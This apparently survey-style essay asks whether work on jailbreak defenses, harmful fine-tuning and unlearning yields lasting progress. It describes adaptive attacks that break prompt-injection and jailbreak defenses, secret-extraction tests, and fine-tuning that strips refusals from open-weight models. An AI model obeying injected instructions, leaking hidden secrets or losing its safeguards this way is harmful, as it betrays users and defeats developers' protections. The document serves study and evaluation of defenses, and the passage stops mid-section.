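# Telling lasting progress from churn in crowded fields of AI safety research

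## What do these three kinds of safety research try to do, and what would count as progress?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of it aims to keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from helping people do serious damage, even when those people work hard to get that help. Three research fields pursue this aim at different points. Jailbreak research deals with the messages people send to a model, research on harmful fine-tuning deals with people who train the model further, and unlearning deals with the knowledge in the model itself. All three produce many new methods a year. Authors usually report that their method beats earlier ones on a shared benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions and scoring rules. Whether these methods produce lasting progress is a separate question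 and harder to measure.

### Training, safety training and three problems

A developer builds a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model learns chemistry, programming and people's home addresses because the text contains all of them.

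The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning toward answers that are helpful and harmless. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer collects pairs of answers, one better than the other, and trains the model toward the better kind.

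Safety training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists personal information, copyrighted text and hazardous technical knowledge among the things that stay in the weights long after release. Each of the three fields starts from a different consequence of this.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but explain it when the user presents the question as a scene from a novel. A defense is any method meant to stop people from getting harmful help out of a model. One simple defense is a second model that reads each answer before the user does and blocks the dangerous ones.

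People can also train the refusals away. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released model on harmful examples, such as dangerous questions paired with full answers, which removes its safety training so that it no longer refuses. Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and mixed in a growing share of harmful examples. As the share grew, the model's answers to harmful questions became more harmful, but its accuracy on the reviews hardly changed, so a check of the ordinary task would have missed the damage. Companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers face the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that even entirely harmless training examples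 can weaken a model's safety training. Open-weight models are harder to defend because the defender acts only once, before release, and the attacker controls every update after that, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*.

The third field, unlearning, tries to change a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, such as a private person's address. The forget set is the data whose influence unlearning should remove (here, the documents that give the address), and the retain set is the data whose influence it should keep (all the other documents, including those about the same town). Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the idea to privacy rules and the need to remove particular records from models already in use. Retraining from scratch without those records would remove them, but this is far too expensive at the scale of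 a modern language model.

The definition of success still relies on retraining. Let *D* be the training data, *D_f* the forget set, and *D_r* the retain set, which is the rest of *D*. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when the altered model's parameters follow the same probability distribution as those of a model trained on *D_r* alone. The definition uses distributions because training involves randomness. Most practical methods pursue a weaker goal. They minimize a weighted sum, λ_f·L_f + λ_r·L_r, in which L_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set and L_r is low when it still does well on the retain set. A small sum does not establish that the knowledge is gone. Researchers therefore use relearning, which means briefly retraining an unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge returns. If a little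 training on other facts about the person brings the address back, the address was probably still in the weights. For a dangerous skill, even the definition of exact unlearning is hard to apply, because nobody can list all the documents from which the model learned the skill.

### The vocabulary of tests

Papers in all three fields describe their experiments with the same handful of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
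| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | A statement of what the attacker knows, can do and can spend | The attacker can send a chatbot 1,000 messages but cannot see or alter its weights |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful result | 30 harmful answers in 100 attempts make 30% |
| Judge | A model that scores whether another model's answer is harmful | A second chatbot reads the 100 answers and marks 30 as harmful |
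| Static evaluation | A test against a fixed list of known attacks | The tester runs the same 200 published jailbreaks against every defense |
| Adaptive evaluation | A test against an attacker who knows the defense and changes the attack to suit it | The tester learns that a filter looks for certain words, and rewords the requests |
| Baseline | The simpler or older method with which researchers compare a new one | A plain word filter, next to a new filter that uses a language model |
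| Ablation | An experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes | A defense combines a new training formula with extra data; the researchers drop the formula and keep the data |
| Replication | An independent repetition of a study, with the same setup or a slightly changed one | Another laboratory reruns the experiment with different random numbers |

### How crowded the fields are

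The most recent count of jailbreak attacks and defenses is in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a kind of survey common in computer security). Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched work from 2022 to August 2026 and found 88 candidate defense studies or methods. Removing duplicates and out-of-scope work left 63 distinct defenses, compared with 116 distinct attacks.

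Research on harmful fine-tuning is younger. In 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote what they believed was the first systematic survey of the subject, and it already named 25 defenses. Zloczower and colleagues cover only defenses that a developer can apply before releasing the weights. They list 15, of which 12 date from 2025 or later. The two lists overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 180 papers published since 2021. Xu and colleagues list six unlearning surveys from 2025 alone that deal specifically with language models.

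These figures count different things (distinct methods in one field, papers in another), so they can't be used to rank the fields by size. They also don't measure quality. A field might have 63 defenses because each improves on the last, or because none solves the problem and researchers keep proposing more.

### Cumulative progress and churn

Here, a result counts as cumulative progress if it survives testing by others and either later work relies on it or it rules something out. A defense can qualify, and so can a measurement that other groups adopt. Showing that a whole family of defenses cannot work under a given threat model can also qualify, because later researchers can stop trying variants of it. Churn is a succession of new methods with better benchmark scores but no lasting gain in protection or knowledge. The term describes a series of papers more than any single one, so ten careful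 papers can amount to churn if each beats the last on the same test and an outside attacker then breaks all ten in the same way.

To apply the definitions to a paper a few years old, a reader can check whether anyone other than the authors has tried to make the result fail, what they found, and how later work uses the result. If later papers mention it only as a row in a comparison table, the next method's row will soon replace it. The paper has added something if later researchers build on its method, use its measurements, or avoid a dead end because of it.

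A new paper has no such history. *OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), presented in July 2026, describes a defense against harmful fine-tuning. Across four models and three datasets, the defense lowers a score for harmful output by about 60% compared with competing methods, while performance on ordinary tasks stays stable. This could be the start of either story, and we can't tell which from the size of the improvement. Two ideas from the philosophy of science help with cases like this, one about series of theories and the other about single tests.

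The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to know what separates a healthy line of research from one that only looks healthy. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he argued for judging whole research programmes rather than isolated hypotheses. A programme has a hard core of central claims, which its followers do not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust when observations go against them. Lakatos thought every programme has unexplained anomalies from the start, so refutation alone does not discredit it. He judged programmes by what their adjustments lead to. A progressive programme predicts new, unexpected facts, and some of the predictions come true. His favorite example was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return. It returned on time, after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, people devise theories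 only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

The parallel with defenses is fairly direct. Suppose an attack breaks a defense, and the next version adds training on that attack and stops it. If the new version stops nothing else, the researchers have only accommodated a known fact. Their work is progressive in Lakatos's sense if they explain why the attack worked, predict from that explanation that the repaired model will also withstand a kind of attack nobody has yet tried, and turn out to be right. Other people can then use the explanation even if they never use the defense. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because Halley's prediction could not change the comet's orbit, whereas an attacker can read about a defense and change the attack. A prediction about security therefore has to hold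 against people who know about it.

Lakatos also asked for patience with new programmes because they may need decades before they predict anything. One broken defense is therefore poor grounds for calling a line of work degenerate. This makes his test more useful for judging a field in retrospect than for judging a new paper.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a minimal requirement for evidence that can be applied to a single experiment. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data that agree with a claim do not support it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". A claim passes a severe test when it survives a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if it had one.

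One of her examples is a model developed at Duke University to predict which chemotherapy would suit which patient. More than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. A student later revealed that the developers had thrown out over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best, so the model could hardly fail on them. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, researchers at another cancer center, kept the data for building the model separate from the data for testing it and found that its predictions were no better than chance.

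To take invented numbers, a defense that has merely memorized the known attacks might pass a static evaluation nine times in ten. A pass is then almost worthless as evidence that the defense will stop new attacks. If an adaptive evaluation would expose the same defense nineteen times in twenty, passing it is much stronger evidence. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly in practice, but a tester can give some idea of them by showing that the same attack breaks defenses already known to be weak. Mayo also distinguishes between being probable and being well tested. A defense that has faced only weak tests may work well, but those tests are no reason to think it does.

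### Why a better score does not settle it

Two defenses could get the same score on a shared benchmark, each cutting the attack success rate from 40% to 5%, for different reasons. One might make the model recognize harmful requests however users word them, while the other might make it recognize only the attacks in the benchmark.

An attack or defense can score well without being real progress. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model which refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so a success rate means little without a measure of how helpful the model remains. They also note that many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless, and that a defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful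 answers that the judge misses.

A defense's results also depend on the underlying model. Newer models refuse more on their own, so Mia and colleagues argue for measuring what a defense adds beyond the model's own safety training. Cutting the attack success rate to 5% is a large improvement from 40% but a negligible one from 6%. In unlearning, Xu and colleagues found that methods that appear to remove knowledge can fail when someone tries to recover it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) documents that researchers do not implement new unlearning methods in all the benchmarks or carry measures over from one to another, so which method appears to be ahead depends partly on the benchmark. And when dozens of methods, each tried with several settings, compete on one benchmark, some will rank at the top by luck.

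None of this makes a good score a bad sign, since a defense that really works should also score well. Four further signals help to tell the cases apart:

- Adaptive evaluation shows whether a defense still holds when the attacker knows how it works.
- Replication shows whether other people get the same result.
- Ablations with strong baselines show whether the new part of a method produces the gain, or whether something simpler would have done as well.
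- Mechanistic understanding, an account of what a method changes inside the model, allows researchers to predict where the method will fail and then check.

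## Do jailbreak defenses hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Most of what researchers know about adaptive evaluation comes from work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". An attacker can make a classifier put a picture in the wrong category by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have been proposing defenses for more than ten years, and other researchers have attacked many of those defenses.

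### The record with image classifiers

Let *x* be a picture, *y* its correct label and *x′* an altered copy. Then *x′* is an adversarial example if the distance between *x* and *x′* is at most some small bound ε and the classifier does not label *x′* as *y*. Attackers usually find *x′* by following a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They repeatedly change the pixels a little in the direction that raises the error most, while staying within ε. The bound makes claims about a defense testable, such as the claim that the classifier still labels 90% of pictures correctly when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 3% of its range.

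Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, which are meant to flag altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. They first ran a strong attack that took no account of the detectors, and six did much worse than their designers had believed. When they then tailored an attack to each detector, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One detector, a network trained to put altered pictures in their own category, caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker did not know about it and none when the attacker did. The informed attacker needed changes only about 10% larger on average.

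The detector that held up best shows how easily a tester can stop too early. It runs a picture through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They found that the quantity their attack was optimizing was badly scaled, replaced it, and then fooled the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have passed an adaptive evaluation. It did force attackers to make changes to color photographs about five times larger, but the changes were still too small to see.

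A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a common cause of many of these failures. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine disrupted the gradient. Some used steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. An attack that follows the gradient fails to find the adversarial examples in such a model, even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing gradients by other means and circumvented six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

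One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a coarse code. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under attack when thermometer encoding was combined with an older defense, adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% using the original paper's attack, but only 30% using their own. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier easier to fool.

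Researchers responded by testing defenses against adaptive attacks. Almost no defense papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected from three leading conferences. Almost all had passed an adaptive evaluation by their own authors, who had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy worked on every defense, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defenses would fail in general.

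Nicholas Carlini is a co-author of all three studies, so this record depends on a small circle of attackers. That would be more worrying if the studies had concluded that the defenses worked, but anyone can check a successful attack by rerunning it, and all three groups released their code. In the 2020 study, the researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

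### What survived, and why

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of two of their nine defenses, and both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, chooses the classifier's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the picture and L is the classifier's error. The inner maximum is an attack. Each training step searches for the changes that most increase the current classifier's error, then adjusts θ to reduce the error on those changed pictures. Because the search finds new changes as the classifier changes, learning to resist one fixed set is not enough. This works only if the inner attack is strong. Thermometer encoding failed partly because it was trained against a weak one, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same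 mistake in several of the later defenses.

Madry's classifier kept 47% accuracy on color photographs under an attack that reduced several of the other defenses to zero. That was a real gain, although the attacker still succeeded more than half the time. The other defense that held up had a much lower claimed accuracy, about 15% when the attacker was limited to changes half as large.

Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change within the bound can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture. Athalye and colleagues left two such defenses out of their test, so the count of seven in nine does not cover certified defenses. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), certified classifiers were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. A proof also covers only the kind and size of change that it assumes, and the survey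 *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack made specifically against certified defenses.

Adversarial training still holds up, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not carry over to kinds of change absent from the training. The same paper finds no defense that combines scale, guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training is cumulative progress by the definition used here, because it has survived years of attempts to break it and later work builds on it. The diagnosis of obfuscated gradients also qualifies, because it gives later researchers reason to distrust a family of defenses. Most of the other defenses in these three studies were churn.

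### How defenses for language models work

Language models face two related attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where someone hides hostile instructions in data that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can use tools to send messages, delete files or spend money. Researchers build similar defenses against both attacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve of them. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection.

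The simplest defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around parts of the text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from other material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, so the model reads it last. RPO automatically searches for added text that makes the model refuse a set of known and machine-generated attacks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself to respond safely to many generated examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks that were not in its training data.

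Filters don't change the model itself. They use a second, usually much smaller, model to check its inputs or outputs and block unsafe text. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mix of ordinary requests and known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google.

The last two defenses run a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming data. If the detector fails to repeat it, the data probably contained instructions that the detector followed instead. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarize. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the data, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

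### The retest of twelve defenses

Few developers of these defenses had tested them against a determined opponent. Nasr and colleagues think evaluation is now worse in this field than it was for image classifiers a decade ago, partly because automated attacks work less well on text. For images, a program that follows the gradient needs little compute and finds attacks more reliably than any person could. In text, a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, so the same kind of program is slow and often fails. Many researchers therefore use a fixed list of attacks that someone else published, or run a generic attack program with little compute. These lists are usually short, and the attacks on them worked against older models. Developers also tend to use known attacks when they build a defense, so it is likely to work better against the listed attacks than against real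 attackers.

For the retest, Nasr and colleagues used a general loop in which an attacker proposes inputs, scores how close each comes to succeeding against the defended model, and improves on the best ones. They ran this loop in several ways. In one, they trained a language model by trial and error to write better attacks. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising inputs over up to 800 queries. They also held a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated judge can be fooled.

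The table compares success rates from static or weaker attacks with those from the retest. Seven of the defenses (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the four filters and MELON) were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Both of their figures come from the retest, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, and the first figure is for the benchmark's standard fixed attack. For the other five defenses, the first figure comes from the original evaluation.

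| Defense | How it works | Meant to stop | Static or weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Added prompt | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added prompt | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Added prompt | Jailbreaks | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 62% | 100% |
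| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter model | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter model | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter model | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter model | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

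The adaptive attacks reached success rates of 90% or more against nine of the twelve defenses. The defenses also rank differently in the two columns. MetaSecAlign does far better than Protect AI under the fixed attack but slightly worse under the adaptive one, so the first column is little help in choosing a defense.

Some of these failures happened earlier with image classifiers. The filters fail as the detectors of 2017 did, because an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two at once. Training on a collection of known attacks fails as early adversarial training did when it used fixed or weak changes to images. Madry's version of adversarial training searches for a new attack at every step, and it has no low-compute equivalent for text as long as automatic attacks are slow and unreliable.

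Nasr and colleagues also attacked models with no defense. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios and the adaptive search in all of them. With Spotlighting, the rates were almost the same, at 28% and 99%. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who had tested a new defense on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have measured a 0% success rate, even if the defense did nothing. The adaptive search did show some differences between defenses on this model. It succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, but 75% with PromptGuard, the same as with no defense.

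As a group, human attackers did even better. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Automated search is therefore roughly as good as a strong individual, and a defense that withstands it may still fail when many people attack it.

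### What the retest leaves open

For jailbreaks alone, the evidence is a small sample of two defenses, both of which broke almost completely. The reasons to expect other published jailbreak defenses to break are the similarity of their methods (RPO also adds a prompt, and Circuit Breakers is another form of training on attacks) and the record with images.

The percentages can't be compared across all twelve rows. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's own benchmark where they could, and a success means something different on each. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a certain phrase, while for Data Sentinel, the attacker had to both evade the detector and make the model do a different task. The 80% for Data Sentinel may therefore reflect a harder goal more than a stronger defense.

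The two columns also count success differently. A fixed attack gets one try at each scenario, while the adaptive search gets up to 800 and succeeds if any of them works, so part of the rise from 28% to 99% comes simply from having more tries. This is the right way to count for security, since a real attacker can also try again, but it is a poor guide to how often a casual attempt would work.

The largest gap concerns how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, their search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort. In one scenario of the human competition, 11.1%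 of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense and 0.4% against the same model with MELON. These figures are rough, because people of varying skill put varying effort into each challenge, and the success rate went up with some other defenses. But they do suggest that a defense can fail in the retest and still make an attacker work harder. Whether the extra work matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

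Nasr and colleagues consider filters a useful but limited part of a larger system, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers, a benefit the table does not show. A developer could reasonably install PromptGuard to stop such attackers, as long as nobody treats its result on a static test as evidence of how it would perform against skilled ones.

### What makes an evaluation adaptive

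After the first wave of image defenses was broken, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out how to test a defense properly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They start from the fact that one successful attack within the threat model refutes a defense, while nobody can run every possible attack to show that it holds. Authors can only try as hard as possible to break their own defense and report that they failed. They consider stopping an attacker who does not know about the defense a bare minimum. Passing that test shows almost nothing, though failing it is enough to reject a defense.

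Together with the later studies, their advice comes down to six checks:

- The attacker knows how the defense works. Security engineers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, because designs leak. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. With MELON protecting the model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it.
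- The testers design attacks for this particular defense, try several kinds, and count an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks half of the inputs and a second attack breaks the other half. Reporting the better attack gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds every time.
- The testers keep raising the attacker's budget until the success rate levels off. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. In the retest of language models, the search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that 800 was enough for that method, though not for every method.
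- The same attack also runs against an undefended model. If it fails there too, as the fixed attack did on GPT-5 Mini, the test can't measure the defense. Image researchers have a related check. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if the success rate stays below 100%, the attack is faulty.
- The authors report what the defense costs ordinary users. Two of the detectors from 2017 caught 70% of altered color photographs only by also raising false alarms on 40% of normal ones. PIGuard has the lowest adaptive success rate in the table, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.
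- If the authors change the defense after a test, they attack the new version from scratch. They also release the code so that others can try, which the developers of seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had not done.

A paper can meet most of these in form and still mislead, as the papers on the thirteen defenses of 2020 did. The words "adaptive attack" in a paper are therefore weak evidence unless the authors explain why they expected the attack to work, what they tried when it failed, and whether it breaks comparable defenses. This standard applies Mayo's requirement of a severe test to attacks.

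### Output filters and structural defenses

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reported a defense that held. The researchers put three secrets, such as an access token, in a model's hidden instructions and set an automated attacker, itself a language model, to extract them. The attacker sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and reworked the ones that came closest. The researchers compared nine configurations, including one with no defense, several with added instructions, one that screened the input, and one that combined everything. Another configuration used output filtering, in which ordinary program code, rather than a language model, blocks any response that contains text from the hidden instructions.

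All five configurations that relied on added instructions or input screening failed, after between 39 and 277 rounds. The one that lasted longest, which placed security rules before and after the other instructions, had leaked only a trivial fragment after 25 rounds. A short test would have made it look secure, which is a good reason for the check on budgets. The two configurations with output filtering leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues put the total at 15,000 attacks over six runs, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. They conclude that program code should enforce security, because the model itself is under attack.

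The zero is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text from the hidden instructions. The filter blocks a response that contains such text, and the scoring program counts it as a leak. A response that gets through the filter will therefore almost always score zero, whether or not it reveals the secret. A reworded or encoded secret would escape both programs, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Rando and colleagues warned of this problem when a filter resembles the judge. The attacker also had no knowledge of the defense, so the study fails the first of the six checks. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends.

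Their own results also complicate the claim that only output filtering held. When they removed the filter from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret scores 0.30. By their measure, then, the other defenses together lost no secret. This result only weakly supports layering defenses because it comes from one run of one configuration, but it is not evidence that layering fails.

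The argument for the filter is stronger than the experimental evidence. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, so a program that screens requests can't list them all. But the developer knows the three secrets, and a program that compares text with them will flag a match whatever the attacker argues. This defense is strong because its task is narrow. It would need extra rules to catch encoded or reworded secrets. Once those rules depend on meaning, the developer would probably need a language model to apply them, and attackers could try to fool that model.

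Other structural defenses restrict what an agent can do once an injection has succeeded. In plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted data, so instructions hidden in the data can't add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their retest because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They add that the designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful, since an agent often has to read an email to know what to do about it.

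In October 2025, Meta proposed a simpler rule, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted data, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An email assistant with all three could read a hostile message, collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. If a person must approve every message to a stranger, the last step fails even when the model has been completely fooled. The programmer Simon Willison endorsed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because he did not expect reliable defenses of the usual kind any time soon. He also pointed out that the rule allows an agent to both read hostile data and change things, so it may do damage without seeing anything private. Meta then relabeled such combinations from "safe" to "lower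 risk".

More recent results give some reason to think that models themselves are getting harder to hijack. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent in July 2026, with 72 prompt injection scenarios that the company had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% for attacks of that kind would be unlikely. But the test made only ten attempts per scenario, while the search in the 2025 retest typically needed 58 queries to break an undefended GPT-5 Mini. The result therefore doesn't show how well the models would resist an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts and learns from each one.

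Structural defenses are much less effective against jailbreaks. They work by keeping untrusted data away from the agent's decisions, or by blocking a known secret or a dangerous action. In a jailbreak, the untrusted party is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, and the harm usually lies in the answer itself. Developers can't list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon the way they can list passwords, so the system needs another model to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Attackers can study that model and try to fool it too.

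## Do defenses against harmful fine-tuning last when the attacker keeps training?

Output filters and limits on an agent's actions work because the developer runs the model and users only send it text. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computers and can leave the filters out. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the attacker can also change.

### The attacker trains last

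Fine-tuning repeats one simple operation many times. Let θ_t be the model's weights after *t* steps of the attack, so that θ_0 is the released model. Let *H*(θ) be the harmful loss, a number that is low when a model with weights θ is likely to give the answers in the attacker's harmful examples. In its plainest form, each step is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · ∇*H*(θ_t)

The gradient ∇*H*(θ_t) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises *H* fastest, so subtracting it lowers *H*. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The defender chooses only the starting weights θ_0, while the attacker chooses the examples, the learning rate, the number of steps, and whether to start again with other settings after a failure. The defender usually doesn't find out about the attack.

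The attacker also has the easier job, since a few harmful examples can be enough to remove the habit of refusing.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defenses that act before release, during fine-tuning and after fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can use only the first kind. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers is in a better position because it can use all three.

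No such defense can last forever, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch. The realistic aim is to increase the data and computing power an attack requires. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Developers of fine-tuning defenses often give a similar figure in training steps, but these figures tend to be too high. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. The best result in tests by other researchers was several hundred.

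### Two strategies and four kinds of loss

Zloczower and colleagues sort their 15 defenses into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to set the released weights so that harmful training has little effect and the model stays safe. The other three use self-destruction, which tries to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. The attacker would then get a model that no longer refuses but is too incompetent to help much.

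Under both strategies, the developer adds something to the loss that training minimizes before release. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates for this. The simplified versions need two losses besides *H*. The safety loss *S*(θ) is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the benign loss *B*(θ) is low when it does well on ordinary tasks.

**Bounded changes (Vaccine).** A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Harmful fine-tuning shifts these activations. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe when they shift:

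min over θ of [ max over ε, with |ε| ≤ ρ, of *S*(θ, ε) ]

Here ε is a change to the activations in every layer, ρ is the largest change allowed, and *S*(θ, ε) is the safety loss when the model runs with that change. The formula has the same form as Madry's adversarial training for image classifiers, except that it changes the model's activations instead of the input image. Five other defenses follow this template. One of them, VAA, identifies the safety examples a model forgets most easily under harmful training and gives them more weight while perturbing the model's parameters.

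**Scrambled representations (RepNoise).** RepNoise tries to leave the attacker nothing to work with:

min over θ of [ *S*(θ) + β · Σ_ℓ *d*(*z*_ℓ(θ), *N*) ]

*z*_ℓ(θ) stands for the activations in layer ℓ when the model processes harmful questions and answers, and *N* is random noise. The function *d* measures how different the two are, the sum runs over all layers, and β sets the weight of this term. If the activations for harmful text look like noise, the gradient of *H* should have no structure that training can use.

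**Simulated attacks (Booster and TAR).** The developer can also run the attack in advance. Booster simulates a single step:

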